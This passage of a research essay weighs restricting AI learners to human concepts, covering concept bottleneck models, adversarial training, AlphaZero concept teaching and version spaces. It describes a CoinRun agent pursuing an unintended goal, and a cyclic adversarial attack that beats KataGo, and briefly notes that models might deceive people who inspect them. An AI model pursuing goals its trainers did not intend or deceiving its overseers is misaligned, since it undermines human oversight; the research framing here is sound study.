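The restriction can help even without an adversary. If a new scanner made the three features match the label only half the time, a model that kept using the old combination would be right 72.5 per cent of the time. The three features are worth using only if each still matches the label more than about 61 per cent of the time.

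Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues studied a similar situation, with many more weak features, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). One strong feature equals the label with probability p, for example 0.95. Each of d weak features is a random number with variance one and a mean of η times the label, where η is tiny. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them predicts the label correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η, or 0.06, can make them look exactly like those of the opposite class.

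They prove that a classifier with an error rate of at most δ on natural data has an accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p) under this attack. When the strong feature is right and the attacker reverses the weak ones, the result looks just like a natural case of the opposite class in which the strong feature is wrong. A classifier can therefore get the attacked case right only by getting the matching natural case wrong. Those natural cases are a fraction 1 − p of the data, so a classifier with a low error rate can't get many of them wrong. For p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on natural data is at most 19 per cent accurate under attack, and one that is 96 per cent accurate on natural data is at most 76 per cent accurate under attack.

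More data would not remove this trade-off, because the trade-off comes from the data distribution. However, Tsipras and colleagues built that distribution so that no classifier could be both robust and highly accurate. Measurements are needed to find out whether knee X-rays or photographs of birds have the same trade-off.

### What concept bottlenecks cost

In the original experiments by Koh and colleagues, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the task. On the 200 bird species, an ordinary network got 17.5 per cent of the photographs wrong, while the concept bottleneck models got 24.0 per cent wrong with independent training, 24.3 with sequential and 19.9 with joint. Joint training lets the model adjust its concepts to suit the task, so some of its advantage may come from loosening the restriction.

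On the knee X-rays, the restriction did not reduce accuracy. The grades run from 0 to 3, and the typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 for the sequential and joint models and 0.441 for the ordinary network. Radiologists use these ten findings to decide the grade, so the list should be close to sufficient. Because the model computes the concepts from the image, they can't add information to it. The small gain must come from more efficient learning, which means that e_C is smaller than e_X in the formula above.

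More recent comparisons mostly find a loss of accuracy, sometimes a very large one. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of bottleneck model with an unrestricted network on the same bird data and on a dataset of animal photographs. Tapli and colleagues used concept lists written by a language model for 100 ImageNet classes and for Places365, a collection of scenes. Their unrestricted baseline was a simple classifier trained directly on the same vision network's output.

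| Study and task | Accuracy without restriction | Accuracy with concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, birds | 82.5% | 75.7% to 80.1% |
| Galliamov and colleagues, birds | 91.9% | 63.9% to 76.1% |
| Galliamov and colleagues, animals | 89.3% | 83.6% to 88.4% |
| Tapli and colleagues, 100 ImageNet classes | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| Tapli and colleagues, scenes | 47.3% | 35.4% |

Much of the gap in accuracy must depend on how researchers build and train the models, because the two bird studies differ by far more than the concepts can explain. The gaps therefore don't measure only the information missing from the lists. In the study by Galliamov and colleagues, the bird models identified about 95.6 per cent of individual attributes correctly, which would mean about five mistakes per bird on a list of 112 attributes, the number that Koh and colleagues used.

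Galliamov and colleagues also added a training penalty on extra information about the image in the concept values. This tightens the restriction, but accuracy usually rose. On a third dataset, aPY, one bottleneck model improved from 79.7 to 86.0 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent for the unrestricted network. Nearly all of that model's original accuracy gap therefore came from how it was trained rather than from the restriction.

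Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, separated these causes by inventing a task whose correct rule they knew. A model classifies pictures of cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". The correct answer depends on body parts, including whether the feet are pointy or flat. There are five pointy and five flat foot shapes, but the training pictures include only six of the ten. Annotators who saw only those pictures would list the six shapes as separate concepts without naming the broader concept of pointiness, so the researchers gave one model that list.

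An unrestricted network was right 88 per cent of the time. A standard bottleneck model was right 84.5 per cent of the time with the correct concepts and 77.6 per cent with the annotators' list. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept value with the true one, which removed recognition errors. Accuracy rose to 92.0 per cent with the correct concepts but only to 85.7 per cent with the annotators' list, about two points below the unrestricted network. The remaining loss was almost entirely on robots with unfamiliar feet. With the annotators' list, the corrected model was right on 77 per cent of those robots and 92 per cent of the others. All six foot concepts are false for an unfamiliar foot, so the model cannot represent whether it is pointy.

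With the correct list and every value corrected, the bottleneck model beat the unrestricted network. This is consistent with the formula, which applies when C comes from the image. A person who supplies the true values adds information that the model had failed to extract, or that the image doesn't contain. For example, the concept detectors could only guess whether the robots had knees. In practice, people also make mistakes when correcting values. When Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80 per cent of the time, correcting every uncertain concept on the correct list raised accuracy only from 84.5 to 86.0 per cent, still below the unrestricted network.

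They also tried three more elaborate designs, which let some information from the image bypass the named concepts and so might have recovered the missing one. None outperformed the unrestricted network on the annotators' list, even with perfect corrections, and each failed for a different reason:

- A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, did encode the shape of unfamiliar feet. A separate classifier trained on those robots could read it with 99 per cent accuracy. The encoding was different for familiar feet, however, so a model that had seen only familiar feet couldn't use it.
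- A probabilistic model, which represents each concept as a range of possible values, replaced its image-based representation with a standard one whenever someone corrected a concept. For concepts it couldn't recognise, the standard representations of "present" and "absent" were nearly identical, so a correction threw away information from the image and added almost none.
- An energy-based model, which learns concepts and labels together, developed a poorer representation of the image because it was learning an incomplete list. Retraining it without the concept part of its objective made it 8 points more accurate.

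The robot task is much simpler than a medical one, so the accuracy losses may differ in size in medicine. The experiment does show that one missing concept can limit accuracy even when a model recognises every listed concept perfectly. Raising accuracy then requires adding the missing concept.

### What adversarial training costs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is the most complete recent comparison for standard ImageNet photographs. It compares the accuracy of adversarially trained and ordinary models on unaltered photographs. The 30 adversarially trained models came from a public leaderboard on which attackers could change each pixel by up to 4/255. On average, these models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or the closest available design, and 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any design, which scored 91.0 per cent.

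The 8.5 points are the better estimate of how much accuracy the restriction loses, because the larger gap also reflects differences in design and training data. The estimate is still rough, because Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from published sources and did not retrain them under the same conditions. Individual gaps ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. The most robust model scored 62.1 per cent under attack and 78.8 per cent on unaltered photographs, 12.2 points below the best ordinary model.

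The loss of accuracy also depends on how large a change to the image the network is trained to withstand. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports the accuracy of four network designs on unaltered photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, after they were trained against increasingly large changes.

| Network | Ordinary training | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1 | Limit 3 |
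|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 79.3% | 77.2% | 74.3% | 69.9% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 75.6% | 69.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.3% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| VGG-16 | 82.5% | 80.0% | 78.6% | 73.9% | 66.5% |

At the smallest limit, three of the four networks lost almost no accuracy, yet ResNet-50's accuracy under attacks of that size rose from 45.9 to 73.6 per cent. This fits the earlier finding that the smallest attacks mostly exploit quirks of a single network. At the largest limit, accuracy fell by between 7 and 16 points. A builder who only wants to remove quirks can therefore choose a small limit and lose little accuracy, but many non-robust features will remain.

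### When human concepts help a learner

The gain on the knee X-rays was a matter of how much data the models needed. Koh and colleagues found that a sequential bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. To explain this, they analysed a simple case in which the concepts and the answer are both noisy weighted sums of the inputs. With k concepts, d input values, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the answer, a large training set gives

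(bottleneck's excess error) / (ordinary model's excess error) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the ratio is at most 0.1. The concepts help when they are few and people can label them more reliably than the answer. The analysis assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts, so I(Y; X|C) is zero.

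However, a learner doesn't have to be restricted to concepts to benefit from them. Koh and colleagues also trained an unrestricted network to predict the concepts as a side task. It got 16.2 per cent of the birds wrong, fewer than the ordinary network or any of the bottleneck models. On the knees, its typical error was 0.425, slightly worse than the best bottleneck models but better than the ordinary network. Much of the benefit seems to come from the extra labels.

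The restriction can improve accuracy when conditions change. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7 per cent of the birds wrong and the bottleneck models 48.2 to 49.6 per cent. Many species share each attribute, so in training an attribute appears against many backgrounds and is less correlated with any one of them. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary list of concepts wouldn't necessarily give the same protection.

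Concepts can also break a hard problem into easier ones. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 1,000 boards with handwritten digits. The concepts were 27 checks, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if it passes them all. The models could leave uncertain boards to a person but had to be right on 99 per cent of those they decided. The bottleneck models decided 53 to 80 per cent of the boards, while the unrestricted network decided only 2.6 per cent. Here the concepts completely determine the answer, so the restriction excludes nothing relevant, whereas the unrestricted network has to learn the whole rule from examples.

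Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, looked at networks that nobody had restricted to human concepts but that happened to represent images in more or less human ways. They measure this with questions such as whether a dog is more similar to a wolf than to a cat, and count how often a model and people agree. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions of this kind, and a student sees a fraction ε of the comparisons the opposite way. Each answer then carries

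1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

useful bits. This is 1 bit when they always agree, about 0.53 when they disagree a tenth of the time, and zero when they disagree half the time. It rises again after that, because a student who almost always disagrees can simply reverse the answers. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, in which students learn fastest when their view of the world is either very similar to the teacher's or nearly its opposite.

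One study compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people, then tested how well the models learned new classes from 1 to 80 examples per class. The most human-like models learned best, and the least human-like ones did better than those in the middle. A similar pattern appeared on photographs that had fooled earlier networks. By one measure of similarity, average accuracy on these photographs was 59.9 per cent for the five most human-like models, 10.3 per cent for the five nearest the average, and 30.9 per cent for the five least human-like. On black-and-white sketches, the figures were 48.1, 26.9 and 38.1 per cent, respectively.

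These are correlations, and the groups of five differ in more than how human-like they are. Larger models and models with more pretraining were often both more human-like and better at learning from few examples. All the BEiT models were very unlike people and learned well from few examples, so the left side of the U may be due more to how researchers built those models than to reversed answers. Similarity to people explained about 20 per cent of the variation in learning from a single example, and the relationship was weaker on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs in the similarity judgements. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also expect human representations to be little help in fields such as protein folding and drug design. Making a model more human-like could make it worse if it moves from the low end of the scale to the middle.

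In *The value of conceptual knowledge*, the economists Davies and Sankar (2026) find a similar benefit in a model of human decisions. Their example is a farmer who has only one trial to learn how well two fertilisers work. If he knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, he can design the trial to measure the effect of nitrogen and draw conclusions about both. Suppose his initial uncertainty about each fertiliser's effect has variance 1, the trial noise has variance 1, and the two effects have a correlation of 0.8. By their formulas, the best single trial reduces his average variance by 58 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent he would expect if he treated the effects as unrelated. In a related field experiment in Uganda, farmers given concepts along with data made more profitable decisions than farmers given only data.

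### Whether the cost grows with data and capability

Davies and Sankar prove that the value of knowing the concepts can rise at first as the farmer gets more observations, but that it disappears with unlimited data because he can then learn each effect directly. Unlike a restricted model, though, their farmer is free to learn anything he can from the data. Unlimited data would eliminate the restricted model's learning errors but not I(Y; X|C), which doesn't depend on the size of the training set. Restricting a model to an insufficient list may therefore help when data are scarce, but it will eventually reduce accuracy if the unrestricted model keeps improving towards its best.

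Experiments with adversarial training show this crossover. When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on few examples, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially for handwritten digits. As they added examples, the benefit shrank, and with the full training sets, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones.

The effect of capability is harder to predict, because a more capable unrestricted model can use more of the excluded information, while a more capable restricted model recognises its concepts more reliably. The first effect widens the gap and the second narrows it. Some results suggest that the narrowing has been stronger so far. On 100 ImageNet classes, Tapli and colleagues found a gap of 1.2 points for ResNet, an older vision network, and 0.4 points for the strongest network they tried, using the best-performing concept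 scorer for each. In the leaderboard data that Bunzel collected, the average adversarially trained ImageNet model trailed the best ordinary model of its time by 25 points in 2019 and about 14 in 2024.

Neither trend is strong evidence that the loss of accuracy will disappear. The strongest unrestricted model in the comparison by Tapli and colleagues scored 96.6 per cent, which leaves little room for excluded features to improve accuracy. Leakage may also hide part of the loss, since bottleneck models without a non-linear step scored over 85 per cent on the same classes even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. The leaderboard trend partly reflects the use of better network designs for adversarial training. The best ordinary score in the leaderboard comparison has stayed at 91.0 per cent since 2022, and the newest adversarially trained model dates from 2024.

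The evidence is thinnest for systems that outperform people, where the question matters most. Nearly all of these measurements come from image classifiers, on tasks where people chose the labels and can usually see why they apply. On tasks where machines already do better than people, human concepts may omit much more of the useful information. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some software now has the structure of a concept bottleneck, with a language model answering fixed questions and a rule turning its answers into a decision. However, their accuracy figures come from robots and Sudoku boards. To find out whether the loss of accuracy grows with capability, researchers would need to train models of increasing size with and without the same concept list, on a task the largest models have not yet mastered, and check each restricted model for leakage.

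## Finding where human concepts are wrong or missing

When a restricted learner does worse than an unrestricted one, the set of human concepts may be flawed in several ways, and each flaw needs a different fix.

Some human concepts are mistaken. People used to count whales as fish, and a learner that knows only whether an animal belongs to that category will expect whales to breathe water. Other concepts are too coarse, as when a chart records "fever" for both 38 and 41 degrees. Still others are missing. Nobody had a concept for the signs of sex in the retina until a network learned to predict sex from retinal images, which gave researchers a reason to look for them.

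In a concept bottleneck model, a false belief about what a sound concept implies does limited harm, because the model's last step learns this from data. If doctors wrongly thought bone spurs were harmless, the model would still give bone spurs a large weight. But it can't repair a concept that groups the wrong cases together, unless another concept in the model separates them.

### A severity grade that misses pain

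Doctors grade the severity of knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which has five levels based on the damage visible on an X-ray. Researchers developed it decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade misses. Surgery and physiotherapy could help only with pain caused by damage inside the knee.

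In 2021, a team from Stanford, Harvard and other American universities tested the two explanations by training a network to predict how much pain patients reported, on a scale from 0 to 100. The network used the same collection of X-rays as Koh and colleagues' knee models, which had learned to reproduce the radiologist's grade. It could use anything in the image. The team trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 others.

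They then compared patients with equally severe arthritis, judging severity first by the grade and then by the network's prediction, and measured how much the difference in pain between groups shrank in each case.

| Groups compared | Difference in pain score | Share explained by the grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
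| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

For race, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are 3 to 16 per cent for the grade and 33 to 56 per cent for the network, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Among patients of the same race, the network's predictions tracked pain better than the grade did. The network therefore did more than recognise a patient's race from the X-ray and predict more pain for Black patients, which could have produced this result on its own. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the grade did, while networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size explained 4.9 times as much on average.

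The grade's five levels are too few, but that is only part of the problem. When the team sorted the network's predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the grades, those groups still explained more than the grades did. Another part seems to be how the grade weighs findings that radiologists already name, because a weighted sum of the grade and those findings reproduces 73 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions. The remaining variation could come from signs that nobody has named, combinations of named ones, or gaps in the records. Radiologists scored most of the findings only in patients who had developed arthritis, and the team counted them as absent in everyone else.

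Koh and colleagues had found that their bottleneck models lost no accuracy on these X-rays. Their comparison could not have exposed the problem with the grade, because the models were scored on predicting the grade itself. A builder who suspects a concept is flawed needs to score the model on an outcome that doesn't depend on that concept, such as reported pain, survival or winning a game.

Suppose hospitals considered a knee replacement for anyone with severe pain and severe arthritis. Judging severity by the network instead of the grade would then raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify from 11 to 22 per cent. The team calls this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide. The network also accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in pain scores, and the grade for 10 per cent.

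The team could not determine which features of the knee the network was using, so they had no new concept to offer radiologists. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) investigated that question with image networks and heat maps in *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity*. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) studied how pain and surgery differ by race within subtypes of the disease in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical discussion of the 2021 study, considers it novel because the team built the network specifically to remedy a disparity. Much of the earlier debate was about algorithms that make disparities worse.

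### What programs learn without human examples

Concepts that people lack are harder to study, because nobody can write them down in advance. Board games help, since the result of a game shows whether an unfamiliar idea works.

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and from games against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had first learned from human experts' games and received hand-designed inputs, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones. AlphaGo Zero received only the positions of the stones. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was weaker at Go.

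Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, reviewed the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded that building human knowledge into a system helps at first but later holds it back, while general methods such as search and learning keep improving as computers get faster. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, add that systems trained mainly on human data cannot go far beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn chiefly from the consequences of their own actions, because an agent limited to the ideas of an earlier century would have inherited that century's false physics.

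AlphaGo Zero is better evidence against learning from human examples than against using human concepts. DeepMind compared a network trained on human moves with one trained on its own games, and both could form any features. The older program's hand-designed inputs added to what it received and excluded nothing. A program restricted to human concepts could still learn by playing which of them help it win, and the comparison did not test how strong such a program would become. Sutton's rule is also about performance, so a supporter of restriction can accept it and still think that some performance is worth giving up.

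A self-taught program can still develop human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts emerged in AlphaZero during training, although it had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones, which do more to determine its moves. A list of human chess concepts would therefore capture much of what such programs use, but would probably miss some of what makes them strong.

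### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If people lack a concept, they may be able to learn it and then add it to the endorsed set. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues have made the most complete attempt at this so far. They first described it in the preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* and later published it as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

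To decide where in the network to look, they first ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games through it and counted how many independent directions its activity covered in each case. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and human games 7,857, even though the raw positions from human games were very slightly more varied. This suggested that the layer held something that human games don't activate.

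To find individual concepts, they used the plans that AlphaZero considers before it moves. In a given position, it explores many continuations and prefers one. Let z⁺ be the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ its activity at the same step of a rejected line. A concept is a direction v in the space of activity for which

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step t,

so that the concept is at least as strongly present all along the preferred line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many directions may satisfy the condition, and the method looks for one that involves few components of the network. The team took their positions from games in which two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. A concept that explains such a choice is likely to be one that AlphaZero learned late.

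Most of these candidates were useless, and two filters removed them.

- **Teachability.** The team collected other positions that fit the concept and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in such positions. If the concept is real, this student should improve on new examples of it, and improve more than a student that trains on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
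- **Novelty.** The team tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the patterns of activity that human games produce, and again from those that AlphaZero's games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better match. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters.

The novelty filter compares games, which are an imperfect guide to what people know. It could classify a plan as new even though grandmasters understand it, because they rarely get the chance to play it.

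Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied 13 of the surviving concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
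| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero combined familiar ideas in a way that was unfamiliar to strong players. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later, a trade that the usual piece values would rule out.

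Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Four grandmasters is a small sample, and the later puzzles may have been easier, though the team assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. Studying AlphaZero's games might also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. The machine students had a comparison group trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had none, so we can't tell from their scores whether they learned the concepts or learned to expect surprises.

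### New words and machine teachers

None of the 13 concepts had a name or a definition. Schut and colleagues describe one as using tactical threats to exploit weaknesses for long-term goals, and warn that their description may not capture it. The lack of names and definitions is a problem for a concept bottleneck, which needs concepts that people can list, label and correct.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for concepts that machines learn, because they think familiar labels mislead. Researchers who find a unit that responds to cheerful and gloomy text will call it a "sentiment" unit and assume it matches their own idea of sentiment. A new word, which they write as "sentiment" with a small M for machine, reminds people that the two may differ. People can also combine the new word with other words to use the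 concept in questions and instructions.

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a language model. They added new words to its vocabulary and learned a meaning for each from examples of preferred answers, without changing the rest of the model. Two of the words stood for human ideas, the length of an answer and the variety among answers, and using them in a request changed the model's replies accordingly. A third stood for what the model itself treats as a good answer. These concepts are modest, and the demonstration does not show whether a person could learn a truly unfamiliar one this way. The researchers accept that having a word for something is different from understanding it.

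Hewitt and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that the gap will close by itself as models grow, in keeping with Sutton's lesson. They reply that this was plausible while machines were catching up with people, but that machines that surpass people will probably widen the gap. The second is that existing words are enough, since a long description can express any concept. They agree that it may, but compare this to having to describe a house every time because the language has no word for it.

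In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest having the model teach people. It would keep track of what each person understands and choose explanations and exercises to match. A chess model might introduce a concept under a made-up name, set puzzles on it and answer questions. They concede that this depends on a cooperative model, and that inspecting a network's workings directly may be better for high-stakes uses where the model might deceive people. One possible safeguard is to alter parts of the network during the conversation and check whether the model's explanations fit the effects.

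### Whether a taught concept counts as endorsed

Suppose a grandmaster learns a concept from AlphaZero and approves it for a restricted chess program. Teaching can help people recognise a feature, but their approval of it is more doubtful, because the system the restriction is meant to control helped produce that approval.

Rejecting a concept because of where it came from would be too strict, since radiologists also learned what a bone spur is from teachers. But other doctors could test what those teachers taught, and the list of concepts wasn't meant to constrain the teachers. If a system supplies the concept, the examples and the correct answers, a person's agreement may only show that the system is persuasive.

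The grandmasters' scores have this weakness because a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so a higher score means closer agreement with the teacher. This is tolerable in chess because AlphaZero's wins show that it plays well. The retina researchers had a better check because they tested each suggested difference on new photographs from people whose sex they knew, and dropped the differences that failed.

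A reasonable standard would therefore require people to apply the concept to new cases without the system's help, and to have evidence for it from outside the system. They would also have to judge whether it is appropriate to use in the decision, which they can't determine from measures of accuracy. For example, doctors might learn to recognise signs of a patient's race in a knee X-ray and find that these signs predict pain, but still refuse to use them to decide who gets surgery.

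By this standard, the retinal differences qualify as features for identifying sex. AlphaZero's concepts qualify only in part, because the grandmasters chose the right move in about half of the later puzzles, and Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Someone could use such a concept to play better chess, but would struggle to notice when a program was using it wrongly.

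### A human concept that Go programs lack

A program that learns without human concepts can also fail to learn ideas that people find easy. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack in which the attacker lets the program build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. The program misjudges the danger to the ring, loses it, and usually loses the game.

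The researchers found this "cyclic" attack by training an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo's 2022 network, even when KataGo was set to search well beyond what superhuman play requires. One of the researchers, an expert player, then learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other programs that lose to it, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

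Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three ways of repairing the fault.

KataGo's developer had started some of the program's training games from positions with rings. The updated networks beat the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network, the newest they tested, with KataGo using 65,536 search steps per move. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness in an earlier network and could get it to give away two stones for no benefit.

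They also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new adversary. The final network could defend against all the earlier attacks, but a new adversary still beat it in 81 per cent of games at a moderate search setting, again using a ring. Training that adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the network. They then replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and the attack worked on that too.

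People see the various rings as minor variations on one idea, about equally easy to defend against, but the networks didn't generalise between them. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the research, suggests this is because rings are rare when a program plays itself, so the networks train on too few of them, and what they learn about other large groups doesn't carry over.

These failures are evidence against the idea that an unrestricted learner will pick up every useful human concept by itself, but they are weaker evidence for restricting it. The programs normally play far above human level, and the missing concept of a ring could be added to a program that keeps all its own features, much as Koh and colleagues improved an unrestricted network by also training it to predict bird attributes. None of the three repairs did this. They supplied more examples or a different design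 and left the network to form the concept on its own.

### A proof built on human definitions

Requiring a system to give its answer in human terms doesn't necessarily limit what it can achieve. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found the proof with the company's model, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

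People had formalized the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before it was proved. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on adding the statement and the theory behind it to Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof uses an unaltered copy of Mathlib and only Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the day after its release, after two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement and several separately written checkers had accepted every step.

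Everything in the proof therefore reduces to definitions and rules that people accept, but they don't yet understand it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that no human has read the proof through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no explanation in ordinary language. *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the institute won't pay the prize until mathematicians understand the argument.

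It is also unsettled whether the proof contains concepts that mathematicians lacked. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of its "new ideas". Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, though he notes that he is not a mathematician. Both could be right, because a new idea can be an unfamiliar combination of known tools, like AlphaZero's queen sacrifice.

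The proof doesn't show which features Claude used to find it. Claude may have chosen the steps using patterns that no mathematician could name, but the checkers would still accept the steps because they examine only whether each one follows. Mathematicians can therefore be sure of the result without knowing how the model works inside. A doctor has no such checker for a network's prediction that a knee will hurt, and can only wait and ask the patient.

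## Working out how far the restriction narrows the learner's possible goals

A restriction can lower accuracy and pass human mistakes on to the learner. The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that the restriction leaves fewer goals that fit the training data.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random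 places, the agent still dodged the enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers didn't intend. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for getting the coin.

Two parts of the agent had even learned different goals. The actor, which chooses the moves, had apparently learned to move right, while the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, had apparently learned to value being at the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times. Each time it went through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall.

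### Counting the goals that fit

A simplified version of the game shows how many goals the training levels did not rule out. In this version, three yes/no features describe each moment of play: whether the character is touching the coin, touching the wall, and at the far right. These features can combine in eight ways. If a goal is a rule that marks each combination as a success or a failure, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible goals.

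In training, the three features always agree, so the learner sees only two of the eight combinations. It has succeeded when all three are "yes" and failed when all three are "no". A goal can count each of the other six combinations as success or failure, so 2⁶ = 64 goals fit the training data perfectly.

These 64 goals are the version space. If G is the set of goals the learner can represent, the version space is

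V = { g in G : g(x) = y for every training example (x, y) }.

A goal is identifiable if it is the only one in V, ignoring differences that never affect a choice, such as doubling every reward. A restriction makes G smaller, and so may shrink V:

| Features the learner may use | Possible goals | Goals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, wall and position | 256 | 64 |
| Coin and wall | 16 | 4 |
| Coin only | 4 | 1 |

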